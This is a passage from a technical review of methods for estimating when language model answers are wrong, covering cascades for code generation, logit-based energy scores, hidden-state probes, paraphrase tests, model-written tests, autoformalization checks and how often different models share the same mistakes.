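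1. Two lightweight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, write five programs each.
2. Each model repairs its programs using the results of the public tests. CAS discards any program that still fails one.
3. It runs the remaining programs on generated inputs and groups those with identical outputs.
4. It combines the share of programs that passed with the uncertainty across the groups into a score. If the score reaches a threshold, it returns a random program from the largest group.
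5. Otherwise, a stronger model, either Qwen3-Coder-485B or gpt-oss-20B, writes 15 programs, which go through the same repair and grouping. The cascade must then return an answer.

The score is

S = αλ − (1 − α)u

Here λ is the share of the ten programs that passed the public tests. The uncertainty u is the entropy over the groups (pooled across the two models, as a later section explains), divided by the largest entropy possible for that number of groups, so u runs from 0 to 1.

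Wei and colleagues set α to 0.5 and the threshold τ to 0.3, so the cascade accepts whenever λ − u is at least 0.6. If all the surviving programs behave alike, u is 0, and six survivors out of ten are enough for it to accept. The four that failed don't count as disagreement, because CAS discards them before grouping.

Disagreement among the surviving programs lowers the score λ − u sharply. Suppose all ten programs pass the public tests, and nine behave alike while one differs. If each program counts equally, u is 0.325/0.693 = 0.47, so λ − u is 0.53 and the cascade sends the problem on. The score would be higher if only six of the ten programs passed and all six behaved alike, even though nine matching programs are more evidence for an answer than six.

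#### Accuracy against cost

The baseline is S*, an existing method that has the target model write 20 programs, repairs them in up to three rounds and picks the best. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Target model | S*: right | S*: cost | CAS: right | CAS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | 87.7% | 7.03 | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.6% | 6.15 | 88.7% | 2.27 |

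CAS cut the cost by nearly two-thirds and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. That drop meant it returned about 13% more wrong programs with the Qwen model and 21% more with gpt-oss-20B. Whether the savings justify the extra errors depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

#### Where the errors come from

The threshold determines how many problems stop at the first stage. These are the results with Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model. The fourth column is the acceptance rate multiplied by the error rate among accepted programs.

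| Threshold τ | Accepted from the smaller models | Right among those | Wrongly accepted, share of all problems | Right overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 14.7% | 79.2% | 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 69.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| 0.4 | 61.6% | 93.3% | 4.1% | 86.5% | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 86.7% | 3.25 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.3, the cascade wrongly accepts a program from the smaller models on 5.5% of all problems. These cases make up about 40% of its errors.

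In the last row, the threshold is 0.5, which the score can reach only if λ is 1 and u is 0. All ten programs, from two different models, must therefore pass the public tests and give the same outputs on the generated inputs. Even then, 5.3% of the accepted programs fail the hidden tests, and no stricter threshold is available to remove them. Some of these programs may be correct but too slow, as in Ravuri's experiments.

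Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 sends more problems to the larger model and reduces wrongly accepted programs by 2.6 points, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 points. The larger model must also fail on most of the problems for which the smaller models' wrong programs had been accepted, or fail on others that the smaller models had solved.

Wei and colleagues also tested the score with parts removed. With uncertainty alone, only 74% of the accepted programs were right. If two of the ten programs pass the public tests and agree with each other, u is 0, even though the eight failures suggest that the models can't solve the problem. With the share of passing programs alone, 68% were right, because programs that all pass a few public tests can still behave differently on other inputs. When they kept both signals but drew every first-stage program from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the share of problems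 with a wrongly accepted program rose from 5.5% to 10%.

#### When the larger model is no better

A cascade also needs the model at the next stage to be more accurate on the tasks it receives. Ding simulated a cascade on the GPQA answers, keeping a cheaper model's answer when its samples agreed and otherwise using a more expensive model's. Accuracies were lower than in Ding's main comparison, so their ranking matters more than their exact values.

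| Policy | Majority answers right |
|---|---|
| Always gpt-4.1-nano | 30% |
| Always gpt-4.1 | 33% |
| Random routing, best setting | 34% |
| Routing by agreement, best setting | 36% |
| Always gpt-4.1-mini | 40% |
| Best possible routing, using the answer key | 44% |

Using agreement to choose which questions to pass on worked slightly better than chance. But the cascade passed them to gpt-4.1, which was less accurate on these questions than the mid-tier gpt-4.1-mini and more consistent in its mistakes. Using gpt-4.1-mini for every question was more accurate than any version of the cascade. Even perfect routing would have added only 4 points to gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy, so it makes sense for developers to compare the models on labelled tasks before building a cascade.

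## Other evidence from the same model

When every sample gives the same wrong answer, comparing samples can't reveal the mistake. It might still show up in the model's token scores, its internal activations, its replies to other prompts, or the tests it writes for its own programs. Collecting most of this evidence takes fewer resources than using a second model. But the training that produced the mistake also shaped this evidence, so it may contain the same mistake.

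### Raw scores behind the tokens

The softmax discards information when it turns raw scores into probabilities. Tokens with raw scores of 12 and 11 get the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, as tokens with scores of 2 and 1. Ma and colleagues suspect that the lost overall level matters, because earlier research found higher scores for inputs that resembled a model's training data. Their measure, semantic energy, keeps it:

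U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

Here zᵢₜ is the raw score of token t in sample i, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in that sample. The outer sum covers the samples in the answer's cluster, and n is the total number of samples. Lower energy should mean a more reliable answer. If five samples share a cluster and their average scores are 20, 22, 21, 19 and 23, the energy is −21. If the last two samples gave a different answer, the energy of the first cluster would rise to −12.6, so the measure also depends on how many samples agree.

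Ma and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and on a Chinese set of short factual questions. Across all questions, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, and semantic entropy had 0.70 to 0.77. The table covers only questions whose samples all fell into one cluster, which makes their semantic entropy zero. The second column is calculated from their precision figures.

| Model and questions | Wrong among unanimous answers | AUROC of semantic energy | Wrong answers accepted when 95% of right ones are |
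|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.67 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 | 87% |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 23% | 0.59 | 88% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 | 83% |

This is better than chance, but not by enough to rely on. For Qwen3-8B on the Chinese questions, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct unanimous answers lowers the error rate among the answers it accepts from 44% to 40%.

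Semantic energy needs no more samples than semantic entropy, but it requires the model's raw scores, and log-probabilities can't replace them. It also has a theoretical weakness, which is that it depends on the overall level of the scores, and training doesn't directly determine that level. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues accept that raw scores behave like energies only because of side effects of how developers initialize and regularize a model.

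### Weighting votes by confidence

A majority vote can also give more weight to confident samples. Althoubi weighted votes by six signals, including token probability, token entropy and output length, and by a combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, that made 280 comparisons with a plain vote over eight samples. If weighting never helped, about 14 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Only five did, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

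The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. They rarely differ because a minority answer needs a larger average weight to win. If six samples give one answer and two give another, the two need an average weight more than three times that of the six. If all eight agree, no positive weights can change the answer, so this method can't correct a unanimous error. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

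In the combined score for Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer tokens appeared to change direction. Its weight was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes, and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. The proposed explanation is that a reasoning model settles on an answer before writing it down, so the probability shows how firmly it settled, not whether the answer is right.

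Althoubi concludes that high confidence at the answer predicts error when reasoning is on, but this evidence doesn't establish that. A signal's weight in the combined score reflects what it adds to the other five signals, so the weight can be negative even if the signal alone tends to be higher for right answers.

Output length, the simplest signal, did surprisingly well. Shorter outputs were more often right, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" also seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81 for one model on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Measuring length takes no extra computation, but length usually lost more accuracy than the other signals on benchmarks it wasn't fitted on.

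#### A limit set by lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, luck limits every signal that comes from the model's own output. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If its accuracy is a and a guess is right with probability c, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

The first term is the share of right answers that did not come from guessing, which a perfect signal could rank above every wrong answer. The second term covers lucky guesses, which can only tie with unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions with four options, so K is 0.18 and the limit is 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which is less bad than it looks because the limit is well below 1. The formula is approximate because real models often choose one wrong option more than the others.

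### Token entropy in small models and in programs

Results for very small models appear to favour semantic entropy over token-level signals. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in more than 90% of combinations of models and questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Semantic entropy over five samples varied much more. For one pair of small and larger models, using semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to the larger model raised accuracy from 15% to 65% on two of the sets.

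The contrast is implausibly large. In one example, a model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal reports that the tokens in such answers have probabilities above 0.999. At that probability, all five samples would be D more than 99% of the time. The token scores and the samples therefore can't describe the same distribution, and the near-zero token entropies may come from how the study measured them.

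The gains are uncertain too. Each result is based on 20 to 50 questions, and none of Mudgal's seven approaches uses the larger model for every question. Passing questions to the larger model when semantic entropy was high was the best approach in 13 of 35 combinations, while using the small model alone was best in 11. The entropy approach failed for Gemma3-1B because that model gave consistent wrong answers, which kept semantic entropy near zero, so those questions were never passed to the larger model.

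A single wrong operator can break a program, but most tokens are routine, so averaging entropy over all tokens hides the few risky choices. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) instead averages the five highest token entropies. Across five models, this had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.66 for the plain average. The method needs only one program and took 2.3 seconds per problem in one test, compared with 7.1 seconds for a method that compares ten programs. For one model, the entropy of the comments alone had an AUROC of 0.375, so higher uncertainty in the comments tended to go with correct code. The paper doesn't report repeated errors separately, but if a model writes the same wrong operator every time, the entropy at that token is low.

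### Reading the hidden states

A probe predicts correctness from the numbers inside the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, built theirs as follows:

1. Take questions from TruthfulQA, which supplies right answers and wrong ones based on common misconceptions.
2. Feed each question and answer to the model, and record its activations at the last token in one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability.
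4. Test the classifier on questions that it didn't see in training.

The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 for eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues compared methods directly on four models, where probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60.

An even simpler rule worked about as well. It reduces the activations to between two and eight dimensions and finds the average position of the right answers and of the wrong ones. The confidence in a new answer then depends on its distances to those two points:

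confidence = exp(−d_right) / (exp(−d_right) + exp(−d_wrong))

An answer at distance 3 from the "right" point and 4 from the "wrong" point gets a confidence of 0.73.

The comparison with semantic entropy is less informative than it looks, because semantic entropy normally gives one score per question. A right and a wrong answer to the same question would tie, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5 regardless of what information the model contained. The answers also came from the dataset, not the model, so the experiment shows that activations differ between true statements and popular falsehoods, but not that a probe would detect a falsehood the model itself repeats. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that probes can detect these, since their probes did best on self-consistent errors.

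The advantage also depends on the questions. For Qwen2-7B, asking the model whether an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about the same as the distance rule. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell to 0.48, while the distance rule scored 0.93. A model's judgments of whether an answer is true are least reliable on misconceptions, so a probe can help most there.

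#### New subjects

Probes may not work on new subjects. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and applied it to three other question sets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a set of questions with accompanying passages, its AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was still present. But the direction in the activations that separated right answers from wrong ones was almost unrelated to the one for TruthfulQA. Training on several question sets together raised the AUROC on an unseen set to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters, but the tiny GPT-2 models gained almost nothing.

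A probe takes little compute at run time, since it needs one pass through the model and no additional samples. The harder part is collecting labelled answers, ideally from several subjects, and getting access to the activations, which most hosted models don't provide. Each model also needs its own probe, since probes did poorly when Cho and colleagues moved them from one model to another.

### Asking the model to judge its answer

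A user without such access can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *P(True)*, the probability that the model assigns to "true", requires one short additional request. Tan and colleagues found it only somewhat better than chance on errors that the model repeats.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model to write down its confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared such estimates with agreement across three additional samples on TriviaQA. Agreement was the weakest signal for both a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three additional samples supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a wrong origin for the ambulance, though these numbers are very small. Confidence estimates also shift with the wording of the request. Equivalent prompts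 moved the estimates for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, although the answers themselves hadn't changed.

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues compared five measures of uncertainty about programs written by three small models. P(True) with several samples correlated best with correctness, and the other four correlated only weakly. They then used the measures to decide when a model should rewrite its program. Although the measures correlated with correctness, rewriting based on them lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 setups, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Rewriting based on verification raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench.

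### Rephrasing the question

Simhi and colleagues showed earlier that many confident errors appear under one wording of a prompt and not another. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by repeating questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. They call an error recoverable if any of these produces the right answer, and persistent if none does and the model never expresses doubt.

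Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", the word Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary errors. A persistent error differs slightly from a self-consistent error, because the model may give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase.

The table shows how common each kind of error was and how well seven uncertainty-based methods handled it. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that a method fixed. The last two columns show results with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

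| Kind of error | Share | Missed | Corrected | Share, doubt invited | Missed, doubt invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 36% | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| Model expressed doubt | 2% | 23% | 0% | 32% | 31% |

That one instruction made the most striking change. It moved nearly all persistent errors into the category of expressed doubt, so the model could say "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it. But a single "I don't know" in any variation is enough for this label, so the model wouldn't necessarily give that answer most of the time. The table also covers only questions the model got wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers the instruction would replace with "I don't know".

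The detectors missed half of the few errors that stayed persistent, although results varied widely between methods. Methods that read internal activations detected persistent errors more often than recoverable ones, which agrees with the evidence from probes. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors, more than any other methods did.

The model answered the median "recoverable" question correctly on only 13% to 17% of paraphrases, so a majority vote over paraphrases would usually still be wrong, and picking out the right answer requires an answer key. A pipeline can instead treat variation in the answers as a reason to abstain. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors, so the test takes about as much compute as drawing ten samples, plus the work of writing paraphrases that don't change the question.

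### Tests that the model writes itself

A model that writes programs can also write tests for them. CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2023, used such tests to choose among candidate programs, favoring those that passed more tests. These tests include expected outputs, unlike the shared inputs that pipelines use to group programs, so all the candidates can fail.

*Code Is More Than Text* uses the tests to score a single program instead. The model writes ten tests from the task description, and the uncertainty is the share that the program fails:

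U = 1 − (tests passed)/10

If the program passes seven tests, U is 0.3. The AUROC, averaged over four benchmarks, was between 0.74 and 0.76 for each of five models, higher than for any existing method in the comparison. Writing and running the tests took about 3.1 seconds per problem in one trial, less than half as long as comparing ten programs. Combining this score with token entropy and with the agreement between ten written plans raised the average AUROC to 0.78. On MBPP with one model, nearly all of the combination's performance came from the tests, and removing them lowered its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62.

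These figures don't separate repeated errors from other errors. The tests help with a repeated error only if the model gets the expected output right when its program gets it wrong. This is plausible for a coding slip, since working out one small example by hand may be easier than writing the general program, but much less likely when the model misreads the task. In the earlier example, where the task is to find the second-largest number in the list 5, 5, 3, a model that counts the two 5s separately will write a program that returns 5 and a test that expects 5.

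#### How often the tests contain the same mistake

Nobody appears to have counted how often a model's tests share a misreading with its code, but two experiments measured something similar. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. The model that wrote the program then wrote new tests, either in a fresh conversation from the task description alone or in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

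Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. Step-by-step reasoning and a round of self-checking didn't close the gap, and it remained even though the tests ran a similar amount of code in most setups. Tests written from the description detected more faults even though they often exercised the faulty behaviour less. This is probably because a model that has seen the code writes expected outputs that match what the code does.

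Even in a fresh conversation, 75% of the faults went undetected. Konstantinou and colleagues had chosen faults that are hard to find, so some tests may have missed the inputs that trigger them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) partly rules out that explanation. It supplied fault-triggering inputs and a written specification, and the resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written code. With the right inputs available, the most likely cause is wrong expected outputs, though these need not match the program's own wrong outputs.

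Automatic repair can make this worse. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that discarding tests that fail on the current program can remove the ones that expose its defects. A pipeline should therefore write its tests before the code, in a separate conversation, and treat a failed test as evidence against both the test and the program.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

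Formal mathematics separates the two kinds of mistake completely. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, so we can trust the reasoning without agreement between samples. But the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or, often, a language model has to translate the original claim into that statement, and the checker doesn't test whether the translation is right.

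*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. It gives three versions in Lean, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. The first is faithful. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set isn't empty. The third is trivially true because comparing a point with itself satisfies it. The false version can't be proved, but the trivial version has an easy proof that Lean would accept. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

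Such errors also occur in published material. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a standard benchmark that nobody could prove as written, and others that translation had made easier. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a reader who examined one textbook from a large translation project. The project reported translating 56% of the book's target statements, but the reader couldn't find a translated statement without a fatal error.

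#### Agreement on a mistranslation

Sampling several translations and choosing the most common meaning can fail like any majority vote, because the most common answer may be wrong. The closest evidence comes from cloud security. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had models translate security requirements into logical formulas, then grouped the formulas that were logically equivalent. In 5 of 20 cases reviewed by experts, the largest group was unsafe to use. Suppose the requirement is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, but the applicable standard requires authorization specific to payments. A formula that accepts any valid credential would be too weak, even if most samples agreed on it. The experiment doesn't show how often all the samples agreed, and its requirements are not mathematical theorems.

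Acar and Goldweber got better results from the same model by asking narrower questions. They ordered the formulas from strict to permissive, worked out exactly how each neighbouring pair differs, and asked the model whether the original requirement allows that difference. This gave a safe formula in all 20 cases. When they asked about each whole formula instead, the result was unsafe in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every formula. On a further 152 requirements, though, the narrower questions led to at least three unsafe choices.

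Asking a model to look for mistakes in a translation works less well. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, three attempts each at listing the defects in Lean translations. On average, a model missed 64% of the defects in all three attempts. An older check, in *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024), translates the formal statement back into ordinary language and uses embeddings to measure its similarity to the original. Embeddings can miss a small change in wording that alters the meaning.

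One check can prove that a translation is wrong without comparing it to a correct one. If a problem has a single answer, its formal statement shouldn't allow proofs of two different answers. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tried to prove each statement with several candidate answers and flagged it if Lean accepted more than one. This flagged 1.8% of 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Among 225 flagged statements from a wider set of experiments, two model judges initially agreed that 83% were unfaithful and 8% were faithful. After being told that Lean had accepted two answers, both judges reversed their verdicts on all of the 8%. The check misses any mistranslation that allows only one answer, even if that answer is wrong for the original problem.

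## Comparing answers across different models

When one model repeats an error, a second model that learned something different may give another answer. Pooling samples from both then reveals a disagreement that samples from either one alone would not. How well this works depends on how often models make the same mistake, and estimates of that range from under 10% to 87%.

### Ensemble semantic entropy

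Wei and colleagues measure disagreement across models with ensemble semantic entropy. Several models attempt the same task, and the method sorts all their samples into one shared set of clusters. If pₗ(c) is the probability that model l gives an answer in cluster c, the pooled probability over L models is the plain average:

p̄(c) = (1/L) Σₗ pₗ(c)

Ensemble semantic entropy is the entropy of this average:

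H = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c)

As before, the share of samples in each cluster can take the place of pₗ(c). The result splits into two parts:

ensemble semantic entropy = average semantic entropy of the models + Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the models' distributions lie from their average. It is zero when all the distributions are identical and can't exceed log L. It corresponds to the disagreement term in the identity introduced earlier, but uses a few actual models in place of all plausible ones.

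Suppose two models each give a single answer every time, so that each has a semantic entropy of zero:

| Model 1 always gives | Model 2 always gives | Average within models | Divergence | Ensemble semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wrong answer A | The right answer | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wrong answer A | Wrong answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right answer | The right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

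The value 0.69 is log 2. A cautious pipeline would abstain in the first two cases and accept the answer in the last two, even though one of those answers is wrong.

Pooling can also lead to correct answers being rejected. If a strong model is always right and a weaker one is right 70% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, pooling equal numbers of samples gives a split of 85 to 15 and an entropy of 0.42 nats. A strict threshold would then reject the correct answer, even though the strong model gave it every time.

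Pooling works on the list-removal task from earlier. GLM4-9B also got the task wrong, but its programs reported positions in forward order, so they were in a different cluster from Qwen3-8B's and the pooled entropy was high.

### Results for programs

Wei and colleagues' earlier count covered problems where at least three of six programs were wrong. When all six came from one model, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

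Some of that fall is automatic, because one model now supplies only three programs and a wrong cluster of five requires both models to make the same mistake. The count also includes problems that one model solved and the other failed three times, where such a cluster is impossible. The rate at which the two models share a mistake when both fail must therefore be higher than 6%. The 6% does show that a pipeline using both models would still produce nearly unanimous wrong answers on few problems.

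Pooling programs from different models also affects how well entropy predicts the share of hidden tests that programs pass. Wei and colleagues drew either twelve programs from one model or six from each of two. A more negative correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed means that entropy is a better predictor.

| Model | Partner | Model alone | Partner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
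| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | gpt-oss-120B | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.67 |

The upper three pairs combine models from different families, while the lower three each use models from a single family. Wei and colleagues compare each pair with the model in the first column, and by that measure mixing families helps more. Adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B made no difference.

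The partner's own score weakens the case for mixing families. GLM4-9B alone did as well as its mixture with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B alone did slightly better than its mixture with the 485-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the mixture of gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B and, to a lesser extent, the two Qwen pairs beat both of their members. The comparison is imperfect because the scores in each column are based on a different set of programs.

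The results for selective generation are stronger. Every condition again used twelve programs in total, so the gain doesn't come from extra samples. The last two columns are calculated from Wei and colleagues' other figures.

| Model and partner | True acceptance at 5% false acceptance, one model | Same, two models | Errors among accepted, one model | Same, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% | 9% | 5% |
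| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% | 10.5% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The share of correct programs before selection works out the same with one model as with two, so the improvement seems to come from better decisions about which programs to accept, not from better programs. The 53.4% gain in "prediction accuracy" in the abstract also refers to these decisions. It matches the relative increase for Qwen3-Coder-30B, where the share of correct decisions rose from 41% to 63%.

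Pooling also seems to break many of the ties at zero entropy. For Qwen3-Coder-30B alone, the true acceptance rate doubled between a 5% and a 10% false acceptance rate, which is a sign of a large tied group. When samples from Qwen3-8B, a model in the same family, were added, it rose from 49% to 77% over the same range. That is less than double, so a threshold of zero probably accepts fewer than 10% of the wrong programs. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen3-8B's samples alone would have judged the programs equally well, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from combining the two models.

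### Having a second model read the answer

Tan and colleagues use a second model without asking it for an answer of its own. Their cross-model probe works in three steps:

1. Feed the question and the first model's answer to another model, the verifier, and record the verifier's activations.
2. Train a small classifier on those activations to predict whether the answer is wrong.
3. Combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

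score = (1 − λ) × s(first model) + λ × s(verifier)

The weight λ is whichever value between 0 and 1 works best on a set of validation questions.

Tan and colleagues tested this on errors that a model repeats in every sample. Across four models and two question sets, adding the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

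To see which verifiers help, they tried four on the answers of Qwen2.5-7B to science questions. Its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small verifiers are better evidence for the idea than the large ones. Each performed slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, yet combining it with that probe helped, so the small verifiers' activations must contain something that Qwen2.5-7B's lack. The large verifiers raise the score more, but nearly all of the combined score comes from the verifier. Much of that gain probably reflects a more capable model checking a weaker one, and a pipeline that can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier might do better by using it to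 answer the question.

Tan and colleagues built the method on the observation that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report far more overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the average was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

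Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. On the smaller leaderboard, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average also shared errors with an average partner about 5 points more often, and the effect was stronger if the partner was also accurate. This makes it hard to choose a second model, because a stronger one disagrees with fewer right answers but is more likely to share the wrong ones.

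Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one.

Ding compared the most common answers of gpt-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The agreement expected by chance takes into account each model's preference for certain option letters.

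| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The counts are small, and the Opus result could be due to chance. But when two models shared a wrong answer, at least 70% of each model's samples gave that answer, on average. The most common answers of gpt-4.1 and a Claude model matched on 22 to 29 of the questions (48% to 63%), and between about 21% and 45% of those matching answers were wrong. On questions this hard, a match between two companies' models is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

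#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The most pessimistic result comes from a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively can produce the right answers, but voting doesn't help because they make the same mistakes.

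The errors are certainly correlated, but the vote did better than this suggests. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so voting removed more than a third of a typical model's errors. The vote scored lower than Gemini partly because ten of the 15 models scored below 80%, and each of their votes counted as much as Gemini's. Without an answer key, a user might not have known which model to prefer.

We can learn almost nothing about the models' knowledge from the 98.4%, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

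A vote must also always return an answer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether disagreement between models is a useful warning. The benchmark's counts suggest it is. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they had chosen the same wrong option on all five, only 5% of the unanimous answers would be wrong. But a pipeline that required unanimity would answer at most a third of the questions, probably the easiest ones.

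### Why the estimates differ so much

These percentages answer different questions:

| Comparison | What the percentage counts | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, short answers | Of one model's repeated errors, those the other repeats too | 9.6% | Near 0 |
| 349 models, mostly ten options | Same wrong option, when two models are both wrong | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, four options | Same wrong option, when two models are both wrong | 60% | 33% |
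| gpt-4.1 and Claude models, four options | Same wrong option, when two models are both wrong | 50–71% | 27–38% |
| 15 models on Colombian law, four options | Same wrong option, among the models that fail | 87% | At least 33% |

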